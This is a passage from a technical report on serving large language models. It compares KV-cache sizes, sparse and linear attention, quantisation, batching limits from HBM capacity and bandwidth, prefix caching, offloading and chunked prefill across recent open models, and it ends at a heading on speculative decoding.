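Here $S_t$ is the state after token $t$, and $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are that token's query, key and value. The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, scales down old content. The term with $k_t k_t^\top$ removes some of what the state already stores under a similar key, and the last term writes the new value. The layer multiplies the state by the query to produce the output $y_t$.

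At every step, the chip reads the state, a matrix of fixed size, and writes it back, doing about seven operations per number. With 16-bit numbers, that is less than two operations per byte moved, so this work is strongly memory-bound, but each step takes no longer with a context of a million tokens than with a thousand. A fixed-size matrix can't keep an exact record of an ever longer text, so developers usually build hybrids, in which some layers keep ordinary attention over the whole context.

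Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of these, with 69 linear layers and 24 MLA layers, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calculates that this mix needs about 24 GiB of cache at a million tokens, compared with 2.5 TiB for a dense model of the same depth and width. MLA accounts for most of this 107-fold reduction, because the dense model stores separate keys and values for every head. The linear layers contribute only a factor of about 4. Below roughly 8,000 tokens, the linear layers' states take up more memory than the MLA cache.

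Two sets of experiments tested how such layers affect quality, and their results seem to conflict. The Qwen team trained three models from scratch, each with 25 billion weights. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in only one layer out of four, and the remaining layers used a 128-token window in one model and Gated DeltaNet in the other. On nine tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming, the full-attention model averaged 49.9%, the window model 51.2% and the Gated DeltaNet model 53.8%. However, most of these tests use short texts, so they are a weak measure of how well a model finds a detail in a long one.

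The GLM team tested exactly that. It took a finished 9-billion-weight model with full attention in all 40 layers and replaced half of the layers. Simply alternating full layers with 4,096-token windows, without further training, lowered the score on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, from 75.3 to 6.5 at 128K tokens. At 4K tokens the score hardly changed. The team then trained each variant on another 190 billion tokens and got these scores at 128K:

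| Half of the layers use | RULER | MRCR | HELMET-ICL | RepoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention (original model) | 75.3 | 35.4 | 77.4 | 65.8 |
| Windows, in alternating layers | 44.9 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| Windows, in layers chosen by a search | 69.6 | 33.6 | 74.6 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| SimpleGDN (a simplified version) | 67.0 | 31.3 | 81.8 | 58.5 |

MRCR tests whether a model can distinguish similar passages in a long conversation, HELMET-ICL tests whether it can learn from many examples in the prompt, and RepoQA tests whether it can find a function in a large body of code. Nearly all the variants lost quality, and the choice of layers mattered a lot. The gain was also modest, because the cache can shrink by at most half when half the layers are unchanged.

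The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the Qwen team trained its hybrids from scratch and tested them mostly on short texts, while the GLM team converted an existing model into one and tested it on long texts. Neither experiment shows how a hybrid trained from scratch compares with an equally large full-attention model at 128K tokens.

### Reading only selected tokens

Sparse attention keeps every token in the cache and chooses at each step which ones to read. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) makes the choice with a small extra component called the indexer, which stores one short key per token. At each step it computes

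$$I_{t,s} = \sum_h w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}\left(q^I_{t,h} \cdot k^I_s\right)$$

for every earlier token $s$. The $q^I_{t,h}$ are the indexer's own queries, $k^I_s$ is the short key, the $w_{t,h}$ are weights that depend on the new token, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The main attention then reads only the tokens with the highest scores.

GLM-5 and its successors combine DSA with MLA. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* lists 78 layers for GLM-5.2, with indexer keys of 128 numbers and 2,048 selected tokens. Each indexer serves four layers, so the model has about 20 indexers. At 128,000 tokens and 8 bits per number, a decoding step reads 0.33 gigabytes of indexer keys and 0.09 gigabytes of MLA vectors for the selected tokens. Reading the full MLA cache would take 5.75 gigabytes, so DSA reduces the bytes read by a factor of about 14. Attention arithmetic, including the indexers', falls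 from 1.4 trillion operations per token to about 43 billion.

Most of the remaining traffic comes from the indexers, which still scan the whole context. If each layer had its own indexer, the saving could not exceed a factor of 4.5 (576/128), however few tokens the model selected. Developers therefore now try to reduce indexer traffic. GLM-5.2 shares an indexer between layers, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next averages the indexer keys over small blocks of tokens and scores the blocks.

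Reading only selected vectors does not make the cache smaller. The next token may need a different selection, so all the vectors must stay available, and the indexer keys take additional space. For GLM-5.2 at 128,000 tokens, the total is 6.1 gigabytes per request, of which each step reads 0.42. LMSYS's *HiSparse* reports that on eight H200s running GLM-5.1, throughput stopped rising once the caches had filled the HBM. Moving unselected entries to the host computer's memory more than tripled throughput at 256 simultaneous requests.

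DSA has better quality results than windows and linear layers. The GLM team converted its MLA model to DSA with 20 billion tokens of extra training and compared the two versions at 128K. Both found every item in one retrieval test. DSA scored higher on another retrieval test (97.0 against 95.5) and on SQuAD, which asks questions about a text (86.0 against 79.7), but lower on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several places (63.0 against 66.3). In a separate experiment with a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training only the indexer lowered the RULER score at 128K from 79.2 to 71.4. Training the whole model on 150 billion tokens brought it within 0.35 points of the original.

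DSA discards nothing permanently, so a token skipped at one step can still be selected later. *GLM-5* overstates this by calling DSA "lossless by construction", since attention to 2,048 tokens is not the same calculation as attention to 128,000, and the HotpotQA result may reflect the difference. On RULER, DSA came within a fraction of a point of full attention while covering every layer, whereas the best of the other variants lost almost six points with only half the layers changed. This comparison is indirect, because the team tested the other methods on a different model with a different kind of attention.

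### Bytes per token in current open models

DeepSeek's V4 models also reduce the number of entries in the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layers that mostly alternate. One merges every 4 tokens into a single entry and uses an indexer to select which merged entries to read. The other merges every 128 tokens into a single entry and reads all the merged entries. Every layer also reads the last 128 tokens unmerged to preserve fine detail.

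Each entry has 512 numbers that serve as both key and value. It takes up 576 bytes because 64 of the numbers use 16 bits each and the rest use 8. An indexer key, stored at 4 bits per number, adds 64 bytes. A layer of the first kind therefore stores 160 bytes per token, and a layer of the second kind stores 4.5. The 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro together store about 4,900 bytes per token, which is consistent with the report's statement that the cache is a tenth the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's at a million tokens.

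DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further by letting several layers share one cache. Only four of its 40 layers create entries that cover the whole context. Three of them merge each pair of tokens into one entry and the fourth creates an entry for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. At 4 bits per number, each entry takes 288 bytes including its scaling factors, and its indexer key takes another 68. Together they take 356 bytes, which at 2.5 entries per token gives the reported 890 bytes per token.

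The next table compares these models with others. The last two columns are for a single request with 128,000 tokens of context.

| Model | Attention | Bytes held per token | Held in total | Read per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, 16-bit | GQA | 327,680 | 41.9 GB | 41.9 GB |
| GLM-5.2, 8-bit | MLA with DSA | about 47,500 | 6.1 GB | 0.42 GB |
| Kimi K2.6, 8-bit | MLA | 35,136 | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB |
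| Kimi K3, 8-bit | 24 MLA layers, 69 linear | 13,824 | 2.0 GB | 2.0 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mixed | Merged and sparse | about 4,900 | 0.64 GB | 0.10 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mixed | Merged and sparse | about 3,500 | 0.44 GB | 0.06 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mostly 4-bit | Merged, sparse and shared | 890 | 0.12 GB | 0.035 GB |

All of these figures except the 890 bytes follow from the models' published dimensions. The model card for Kimi K2.6 doesn't give the size of the latent vector, but the configuration file for its predecessor, K2.5, on Hugging Face lists the usual 512. A 16-bit cache would roughly double the bytes per token for the two Kimi models and GLM-5.2. The totals for Kimi K3 include 0.2 gigabytes for the states of the linear layers, assuming 16 bits per number. The chip also has to write these states back.

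The bytes read per step differ by a factor of about 1,200 between the first row and the last, which changes whether reading the weights or reading the cache takes up most of a step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up at least 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Its cache traffic therefore overtakes its weight traffic only at about 8,000 requests, compared with four for Llama-3-70B. For such a model, a larger batch still raises throughput at long context, because the requests share the weights, which make up most of what the chips read.

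DeepSeek's reports say less about how much this compression reduces model quality. They show that models with very small caches can perform well. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash overall with a quarter of the cache per token. But it also has almost twice as many weights and was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller cache.

### Fewer bits and fewer tokens

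An operator who can't redesign a model can still shrink its cache by quantising it, which means storing each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts both the cache's size and the bytes read from it by a factor of almost four. The chip has to convert the numbers back before multiplying them, which adds some arithmetic.

Keys are hard to store in few bits because a few positions in the key vectors have much larger values than the rest. A single scale for the whole vector would round away the small values. Singh describes two methods that deal with this. KIVI, which uses 2 bits, gives each position in the keys its own scale and keeps the most recent tokens at full precision. KVQuant stores the extreme values separately, and at 3 bits it raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.1. Simpler methods lose quality quickly below 4 bits.

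Training can prepare a model for the rounding. DeepSeek did this for the 4-bit cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and reports "only marginal performance degradation", without giving numbers. It kept the cache for the window of recent tokens at 8 bits because it proved sensitive to rounding.

Token eviction deletes tokens that seem unimportant. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, H2O keeps those that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV uses the end of the prompt to choose which earlier tokens to keep. According to Singh, SnapKV comes close to the full cache's average scores on long-context tasks while keeping about a quarter of the tokens. The main risk, which averages can hide, is that the model can't recover a deleted token if a later question depends on it. Tasks that may require any part of the text therefore fail abruptly once the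 cache gets too small. This matters more than a slightly lower average for a coding agent that returns to an early file after hours of work.

### How much faster a smaller cache makes decoding

When memory traffic sets the speed, the time for a step is proportional to the bytes it reads. Reading the weights takes as long as reading $s^*$ tokens of every request's cache, where $s^*$ is the crossover context length. A step at context length $s$ then takes a time proportional to $s^* + s$. If a method shrinks the cache by a factor $c$, this falls to $s^* + s/c$, and the speedup is

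$$S = \frac{s^* + s}{s^* + s/c} = \frac{c\,(s + s^*)}{s + c\,s^*}$$

The speedup is close to 1 at short contexts and approaches $c$ at very long ones. Suppose an operator stores the cache of Llama-3-70B at 2 bits instead of 16, so that $c$ is 8, and each user's context is 128,000 tokens. For a single user, the crossover is at 427,000 tokens and decoding becomes only 1.25 times as fast. In a batch of 32, the crossover is at 13,400 tokens and decoding becomes 4.8 times as fast.

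This explains much of the disagreement between published speedups. Cache compression shows almost no benefit in tests with small batches or short contexts, but a large one in tests on the other side of the crossover. Measurements of attention alone leave out the weights, which amounts to setting $s^*$ to zero. The Qwen team reports that its sparse attention decodes 4.9 times as fast as dense attention at a million tokens, but that is "at the kernel level", meaning for the attention routine alone, so the whole model gains less.

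Combining two methods gives a smaller speedup than the product of their separate speedups. In Singh's example with a single user and 512,000 tokens, a 2-bit cache gives a speedup of 1.91×, and halving the number of tokens gives 1.37×. Together they give 2.05× rather than 2.6×, because the weights still have to be read in full.

Under this rule, $S$ can never exceed $c$, so reading fewer bytes can't fully explain a speedup larger than $c$. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* repeats Moonshot's claim that linear attention makes decoding up to 6.3 times as fast at a million tokens. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports almost the same ratio for the earlier Kimi Linear, with 1.84 milliseconds per token against 11.48 for MLA. But 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep a growing cache, so at a fixed batch size it could decode at most 3.9 times as fast. The rest of the speedup probably comes from larger batches,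 which fit into memory because each request uses less of it.

Chauhan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combine compressed keys with token eviction in *Angle-Domain Attention and Rate–Distortion Retention for Memory Bounded LLM Inference*. On three models with contexts of 8K to 128K, they report 24–42% fewer stored bytes at matched quality and 1.55 to 1.72 times the throughput. Even if reading the weights took no time, a 42% reduction would allow a speedup of at most 1.72 times, and a 24% reduction at most 1.32 times. The smallest reported speedup exceeds the second limit, so some of the gain must come from elsewhere, such as larger batches or a baseline that moved more data than necessary.

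Finally, the rule assumes that decoding is memory-bound both before and after compression. This assumption can fail with MLA. If Kimi K2.6 checks three tokens per pass on a GB200, its attention is already compute-bound with an 8-bit cache. A 4-bit cache would save memory but hardly speed up attention unless the arithmetic also took less time.

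## How many requests one system can hold, and at what speed

A smaller cache speeds up decoding partly because more requests fit into memory together. Memory capacity and memory bandwidth both limit how many requests a system can decode at once. The weights and the cache of every running request have to fit into HBM, and the chips have to read all of that data within the time allowed for one token.

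Let $M$ be the system's HBM in bytes, $B$ its memory bandwidth, $W$ the size of the weights and $C$ the size of one request's cache. If each user should get $r$ tokens per second, and the software reaches a share $\eta$ of the peak bandwidth, the two ceilings are

$$b_{\text{capacity}} = \frac{M - W}{C}, \qquad b_{\text{speed}} = \frac{\eta B/r - W}{C}$$

In the second formula, $\eta B/r$ is the number of bytes the chips can read in one step. The lower of the two ceilings is the actual limit.

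Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of HBM. Llama-3-70B's weights take up 140 gigabytes, which leaves room for 11 requests with 128,000 tokens of context each. At 30 tokens per second and full bandwidth, the chips could read the caches of 17 such requests per step, so memory capacity is the limit. At 60 tokens per second, bandwidth limits the system to 7 requests.

Chip makers can't easily raise the first ceiling by adding more HBM. Kiyawat and Skadron (2026) explain in *Reimagining LLM Inference Infrastructure with Memory-Centric KV Cache Servers* that HBM stacks have to sit along the edges of the chip, where the H100 has no space left. Another stack would need a larger chip than current manufacturing allows, and taller stacks would be very hard to cool.

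### The time to read the whole memory once

The two ceilings are equal when $\eta B/r = M$, which means that one step takes exactly as long as reading all of the HBM once. At full bandwidth this time is $M/B$:

| System | HBM | Bandwidth | Time to read it all | Speed at which the ceilings meet | Same, at 30% of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms | 42 tokens/s | 13 tokens/s |
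| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 23 ms | 43 tokens/s | 13 tokens/s |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 20.7 TB | 576 TB/s | 36 ms | 28 tokens/s | 8 tokens/s |

Memory capacity limits the number of requests up to the speed in the last two columns, and bandwidth limits it at higher speeds. Neither $W$ nor $C$ appears in the condition, so with dense attention this crossover speed is the same for every model and context length. A longer context lowers both limits in the same proportion.

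Dwarkesh's *Reiner Pope*, the transcript of the lecture behind the study cards mentioned earlier, gives a rule of thumb of about 20 milliseconds to read the full memory once for many generations of HBM, and about 15 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Pope reasons that a longer step would leave time to read the memory twice, but rereading the same weights and caches gains nothing. Operators can therefore start a new step about every 20 milliseconds with whatever requests are ready. A request that just misses a step waits at most 40 milliseconds for its next token.

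Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, reach the same result with a more detailed performance model. Their standard chip has 96 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, so reading all of that memory takes 24 milliseconds. When they increased the batch size until the memory was full, each user with 128K tokens of context got 41 to 43 tokens per second on nearly every system, whether the model was Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-405B or DeepSeek-V3. On eight chips, Llama-3-70B gave each user 43 tokens per second at both 4K and 128K tokens of context, but total output fell from 48,000 to 1,500 tokens per second at the longer context because far fewer users fit. The rule fails for large systems with short contexts. With 128 chips and 4K tokens of context, DeepSeek-V3 users got only 17 tokens per second, probably because the batch was so large that arithmetic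 took longer than reading memory.

### Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack

The following figures are calculations, and they leave out speculative decoding. Kimi K2.6 has about 500 gigabytes of weights at 4 bits. With an 8-bit cache, a request with 128,000 tokens of context takes up 4.5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13,400 gigabytes of HBM, so the capacity ceiling is

$$\frac{13{,}400 - 500}{4.5} \approx 2{,}900 \text{ requests}$$

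Suppose each user should get 35 tokens per second, the minimum that Epoch AI assumes. A step can then last 28.6 milliseconds. At 30% of peak bandwidth, the share that Epoch AI fitted to benchmark results, the rack reads 4,940 gigabytes in that time, and the speed ceiling is

$$\frac{4{,}940 - 500}{4.5} \approx 990 \text{ requests}$$

Rounding the cache down to 4 gigabytes per request gives limits of about 3,200 requests from capacity and 1,100 from bandwidth. Either way, bandwidth allows only about a third as many requests as capacity. The next table repeats the calculation for other speeds and context lengths.

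| Ceiling on the number of requests | 25,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, at any speed | 14,700 | 2,900 | 1,400 |
| Bandwidth, 10 tokens/s per user | 19,100 | 3,700 | 1,900 |
| Bandwidth, 20 tokens/s per user | 9,300 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Bandwidth, 35 tokens/s per user | 5,100 | 990 | 490 |
| Bandwidth, 100 tokens/s per user | 1,400 | 270 | 140 |

Memory capacity is the limit only in the row for 10 tokens per second. A GB300 rack could hold about 4,500 requests of 128,000 tokens instead of 2,900, but it has the same bandwidth, so it could still serve only about 990 of them at 35 tokens per second.

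The result depends heavily on the 30% bandwidth figure. At full bandwidth, the rack could read the caches of about 3,500 requests at 35 tokens per second, and memory capacity would be the limit instead. The bandwidth and capacity limits are equal at 81% of peak bandwidth.

The other inputs matter less. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* lists the full-size 4-bit weights at 584 gigabytes rather than 500, which lowers the ceilings by 2% at most. Software also reserves some HBM. In a test of GLM 5.3, vLLM could use 92% of the memory, and the same share here would reduce the capacity ceiling to about 2,600. The assumption that the rack stores each cache only once matters more. MLA stores a single vector for all heads, so if an operator splits one request's heads over eight chips, each chip needs its own copy.

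High speeds are harder to reach than the table suggests. SemiAnalysis measured Kimi models on GB200 racks with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 64 tokens per second per user, the racks processed 8,980 tokens per second per chip. Throughput per chip fell to 1,545 at 103 tokens per second per user and to 733 at 141. The formula predicts a drop of about 27% from 64 to 141, but the measured drop is 92%.

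Part of the explanation is that every step has fixed delays, such as communication between chips, which don't shrink with the batch. In Epoch AI's fit, they total 5 milliseconds per step. Subtracting that from the time available for reading memory lowers the ceiling at 128,000 tokens of context from 990 to about 800 requests at 35 tokens per second, and from 270 to about 80 at 100 tokens per second. This also helps explain the prices of "fast modes". Dwarkesh mentions coding products that charge 6 times as much for 2.5 times the speed, and Pope attributes the higher price mainly to smaller batches.

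### Economies of scale from batching

An operator pays for chips by the hour, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the chips produce in that time. When memory traffic sets the pace, the cost is proportional to the bytes read per token:

$$\frac{W}{b} + C$$

A larger batch reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

In *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* (2023), Erdil used the first term to argue that large providers can serve a model at a lower cost per user. Erdil's example is a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights on 20 H100s. A step for one user takes about 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic and 27 milliseconds of reading the weights, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.2% of the time. Erdil estimated that a provider needs about 1,000 simultaneous users to use the chips well, or at least 144,000 users in total if each person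 uses the service for 10 minutes a day. Someone running the model alone might pay a thousand times as much as a large provider's customer.

Pope's more recent estimate is similar. A model as sparse as DeepSeek's needs a batch of about 2,000 requests, which works out to roughly 128,000 tokens per second. Pope puts that at a thousandth of Google's Gemini traffic. By these estimates, a provider has to be large, but it can be much smaller than Google.

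Both estimates leave out the cache. Erdil mentions it but assumes that the data stored for each user is much smaller than the model. That was reasonable for the short contexts of 2023, but it does not hold for many long ones. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3-70B reads 182 gigabytes per token for a single user and would read 42 with an unlimited batch, so batching can raise throughput by at most 4.3 times. At 10,000 tokens the maximum is 44 times, and at 1,000 tokens it is about 290 times, because arithmetic becomes the limit.

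Kimi K2.6 has a much smaller cache, so batching keeps helping at larger batch sizes. With 128,000 tokens of context, going from 100 to 1,000 requests reduces the traffic per token from 9.5 to 5 gigabytes. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 saves only another 5%. At 8,000 tokens of context, the same doubling would save about a third.

Kiyawat and Skadron's comparison of hardware for DeepSeek-R1 shows how much batching can still matter. They calculate that 19 H100s produce 679 tokens per second with answers of up to 32,000 tokens. However, they assume that every token needs its own full read of the active weights, whereas requests in a batch can share reads. Based on the paper's figures for memory, bandwidth and cache size, the chips can hold about 170 requests of average length. Reading all the weights once per step for the whole batch would give about 5,800 tokens per second, more than eight times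 as many.

A large system also has an advantage that does not fade with longer contexts, because it needs only one copy of the weights. Davies and colleagues calculate that, for DeepSeek-V3 at 128K tokens, eight chips produce about 1,400 tokens per second and 128 chips produce 112,000, which is 80 times the output from 16 times the hardware. The weights nearly fill the small system's memory but leave most of the large system's memory free for caches. This favours operators who can fill a whole rack, but a second rack with its own copy of the weights would bring no further gain of this kind.

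### Prefix caching

The Kimi example counts only decoding. If 990 users each receive a 1,000-token answer at 35 tokens per second, about 35 answers finish every second. If each new request brought an entirely new context of 128,000 tokens, the rack would also have to prefill about 35 contexts every second. Each prefill takes about 70 milliseconds at the rack's peak arithmetic rate, so 35 would need about 2.4 seconds of arithmetic every second, which is impossible. The rack can decode for 990 users only if other chips do the prefill or most of the context is already in storage.

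With prefix caching, the server keeps the keys and values after a request ends. When another request arrives, the software looks for the longest stored text that matches its beginning, loads the corresponding keys and values, and runs prefill only on what follows. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference with KV Offloading* (Meng et al., 2026) describes how two serving programs find the match. vLLM compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text. SGLang uses a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch.

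The match has to start at the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. For example, if an application puts the current time at the top of its prompt, nothing after it can match. The method suits agents because they mostly add text to the end of their existing context. Adding 875 tokens, the median in Zhu and colleagues' traces, to a stored context of 128,000 takes the GB200 rack about 1 millisecond of arithmetic, instead of the 70 it would take to process the whole context again.

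Prefix caching does not reduce how much data the GPU reads during decoding. As *HBF Sucks?* (2026) notes, the server has to bring the stored blocks to the GPU, and decoding then reads them again at every step. The exception is text that several running requests share, such as a common set of instructions. The system can store the blocks for that text once and read them once per step for all of those requests.

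Stored contexts also take up memory while their users are reading an answer or waiting for a tool to finish. In the Kimi example at 35 tokens per second, the running requests and the weights use about 4.9 of the rack's 13.4 terabytes. The rest could hold about 1,900 waiting contexts, or about 3,500 on a GB300 rack, which has more memory. Extra HBM is therefore useful even when bandwidth limits the number of running requests. But a service may have many more waiting contexts than fit, and it then has to delete some or move them elsewhere.

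### Offloading to host memory and disk

Moving caches out of HBM is called offloading. The usual destinations are host memory, which belongs to the server's ordinary processor, and flash drives or disks. These are larger and cheaper than HBM, but much slower.

Pope derives a rule for choosing between them. Storing $x$ bytes for a time $T$ occupies a share $x/M$ of a device for that time, and reading them back occupies its full bandwidth for $x/B$. The two costs are equal when

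$$T = \frac{M}{B}$$

which is again the time to read the whole device once. For longer waits, holding the data costs more than fetching it, so a slower and cheaper device makes more sense. Pope's rough figures are 20 milliseconds for HBM, 1 to 10 seconds for host memory, a minute for flash and an hour for spinning disks. Some providers sell prompt storage for five minutes or one hour, and Pope guesses from this that they use flash and disks.

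Most GPUs connect to host memory through PCIe, a standard link with a peak of 64 gigabytes per second in each direction for its fifth generation. Let $n$ be the number of stored tokens, $m$ the number of new ones, $k$ the cache bytes per token, $F$ the operations per new token, $L$ the speed of the link and $A$ the GPU's arithmetic rate. Meng and colleagues calculate that loading takes longer than computing when

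$$\frac{n}{m} > \frac{F}{k}\cdot\frac{L}{A}$$

For Llama-3-70B on an H100, this threshold is about 14 stored tokens per new one according to the specifications, but it was 2 in the team's tests, mainly because the link reached only 15 gigabytes per second. Real ratios are far higher, with a median of about 100 in a set of ChatGPT conversations and 5,000 in a set of questions about books and film scripts. For coding agents, the medians of 119,000 stored tokens and 875 new ones imply a ratio of about 136.

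When Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, ran on a server with eight H100s, transfers took 99% of the time with about 65,000 stored tokens and 64 new ones, and 88% with 8,000 stored and 128 new. In replays of requests modelled on the conversations and the book questions, the GPUs drew on average only 28% and 22% of their rated power, respectively.

Offloading can still save time despite these percentages. The 99% compares loading with the little arithmetic that remains after a cache hit, but without loading, the system would have to process the whole context again. For Llama-3-70B with 128,000 tokens, sending the cache through a single link at 15 gigabytes per second takes 2.8 seconds, while recomputing it takes about 7 seconds on eight H100s. The advantage is smaller for shorter contexts, because attention makes up less of the arithmetic. *Building py-kvcache* (2026), a study of offloading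 in vLLM, warns that loading can take longer than recomputing when prompts are short, few tokens match or the GPU is very fast.

The test also stopped after one output token, so the 99% is a share of the wait for the first token. Loading the Qwen cache of about 12.5 gigabytes takes 0.8 seconds at 15 gigabytes per second. Generating 214 tokens, the median output in the coding-agent traces, would take another 6 seconds at 35 tokens per second. A server can also decode other requests during the transfer, which was not possible in the prefill-only test.

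Loading from storage on the network can still hold up a whole cluster. *DualPath* (2026) studied this problem for agents whose calls add an average of only 429 tokens to a long stored context. It calculates that DeepSeek-V3.2 has to load about 22 gigabytes of cache for every thousand trillion operations of prefill. A GPU that performs that many operations in a second would need about 22 gigabytes per second from storage to stay busy. Usually, only the servers that do prefill load caches, so their storage connections are overloaded while those of the decoding servers have capacity to spare. *DualPath* proposes loading part of the data through the decoding servers and sending it to the prefill servers over the faster network between GPUs.

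### Keeping only selected tokens in HBM

Ordinary offloading helps waiting requests, but it doesn't let more requests run at once. Dense attention reads the entire cache at every step, and reading 4.5 gigabytes over PCIe takes 70 milliseconds even at the link's peak rate. The software therefore has to copy the whole cache back into HBM before decoding can continue. If HBM fills up while requests are running, vLLM can stop one request and either delete its cache and recompute it later, or move the cache to host memory.

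With sparse attention, each step reads only a few selected tokens, so memory capacity, rather than bandwidth, limits the number of requests over a wider range of speeds. For example, a model with Kimi K2.6's weights and GLM-5.2's cache would store 6.1 gigabytes per request at 128,000 tokens but read only 0.42 gigabytes per step. On a GB200 rack at 35 tokens per second, bandwidth would allow about 10,600 requests, but capacity would allow only 2,100. Capacity would remain the limit up to about 120 tokens per second, compared with 13 for dense attention.

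One remedy is to keep the full cache in host memory and only the selected tokens in HBM. *DualDecoder* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. With the full cache in HBM, an 8-billion-weight model could run 4 requests at a time. With ShadowKV, an earlier system that offloads most of the cache, it could run 24. If the caches had taken up no HBM, 120 would have fit.

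In a separate test, the full-cache system produced 52 tokens per second with a batch of 8, and ShadowKV produced 157 with a batch of 48. The team estimates that the full-cache system lost 72% of the throughput the hardware could have delivered, and that ShadowKV lost 35%. These percentages are rough, since they imply different maximums, 186 and 241 tokens per second, for what should be the same hardware and model.

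ShadowKV falls short of 120 requests because it keeps extra data in HBM to reduce slow transfers, including a compressed copy of the keys. In one test, such data filled up to 64% of GPU memory. DualDecoder avoids most of it by fetching tokens in advance. At each step the model also guesses the next token, and the software uses that guess to predict which stored tokens the next step will select. The guess is often wrong, but on average the prediction still covers 88% of the cache entries that step needs. The software fetches the rest before attention starts, so a wrong guess adds time but doesn't change which tokens attention reads.

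DualDecoder's headline figure of 2.62 times ShadowKV's throughput is its best case, measured with a 32-billion-weight model at 128K tokens. With the same model, the ratio was only 1.14 at 64K and 1.32 at 256K.

HiSparse applies the same idea to models with built-in sparse attention. It keeps a small buffer of recently selected tokens in HBM and fetches missing tokens from host memory. When the buffer is full, it replaces the least recently used tokens. LMSYS reports up to five times the throughput for GLM-5.1 with long contexts. With few simultaneous requests, HiSparse was slightly slower than keeping everything in HBM, because the transfers took time and the saved memory wasn't needed.

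vLLM's version avoids most of that loss by moving tokens out only when HBM runs short. Its default buffer holds twice as many tokens as the model selects per step. For GLM-5.2's dimensions at 128,000 tokens, that buffer takes up about 0.2 gigabytes and the indexer keys, which have to stay in HBM, another 0.3. A running request then needs about 0.5 gigabytes of HBM instead of 6.1. vLLM says that the method lets GLM 5.3 use its full window of a million tokens on eight H200s for the first time, although its published benchmark had a limit of 142,000 tokens per request. The indexer keys still grow with the context. At a million tokens they would take up about 2.6 gigabytes per request in GLM-5.2, far more than the buffer, and HBM would again limit how many requests can run.

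## Scheduling methods and chips that respond to the imbalance

When eight H100s decode Llama-3-70B for eight users with 128,000 tokens of context each, the arithmetic units are idle about 97% of the time. An operator can give them more work in each step by processing part of another user's prompt or by checking several guessed tokens at once. The operator can also run prefill and decoding on separate machines, so the decoding machines can use chips with less arithmetic capacity.

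### Chunked prefill

If the eight H100s stopped decoding to process a new 128,000-token prompt, all eight users would wait about 7 seconds for their next token. Chunked prefill avoids this by spreading the prompt over many decoding steps:

1. The scheduler sets a maximum number of tokens per step.
2. It reserves one place for each request that is decoding and fills the remaining places with the next piece of the waiting prompt.
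3. All these tokens pass through each weight matrix together, so one read of the weights serves both kinds of work.
4. Attention handles each request separately. The piece of prompt attends to itself and to the earlier pieces, and its keys and values go into the cache.
5. After the last piece, the new request gets its first output token and joins the decoding requests.

The chips take 5.2 milliseconds to read the weights, and in that time they can run about 295 tokens through the weight layers. Decoding supplies only 8 of those tokens, so the chips can also process about 287 prompt tokens without slowing these layers.

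Attention benefits much less because the new prompt doesn't use the eight users' caches, which take the chips another 12.5 milliseconds per step to read. The idle arithmetic units could work on the prompt's own matrices during those reads, but software usually runs operations one at a time. A request's feed-forward work also can't start until its attention in that layer has finished.

In pieces of 287 tokens, the 128,000-token prompt takes 446 steps. The total time for the prompt and 446 tokens for each of the eight users depends on how much the work overlaps:

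| Schedule | Time at the chips' peak rates |
|---|---|
| Prefill first, then decoding | 12.9 s |
| Chunked prefill, one operation at a time | 10.6 s |
| Chunked prefill, perfect overlap of arithmetic and reading | 8.3 s |

The first two rows differ by 2.3 seconds, which is the time it takes to read the weights 446 times. To get closer to the last row, a chip has to read caches while it is still multiplying weights. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) simulated a chip that does this by reading ahead into a large on-chip buffer. Without the buffer, a step with 32 requests would take up to 1.6 times as long. They say the H100 has too little on-chip memory to read that far ahead.

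With 2,048-token pieces of the prompt, the weight layers alone take 36 milliseconds, and each step takes about 49 milliseconds instead of 18, which every user notices. Very small pieces, however, leave arithmetic units idle and make the chips read the prompt's growing cache more often.

There may also be too little prefill to use the idle arithmetic capacity. The median coding-agent call adds 875 new tokens and produces 214. While eight such requests decode 214 tokens each, they bring about 7,000 new tokens of prefill, but the weight layers have spare capacity for 61,000, so most of it goes unused.

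### Speculative decoding

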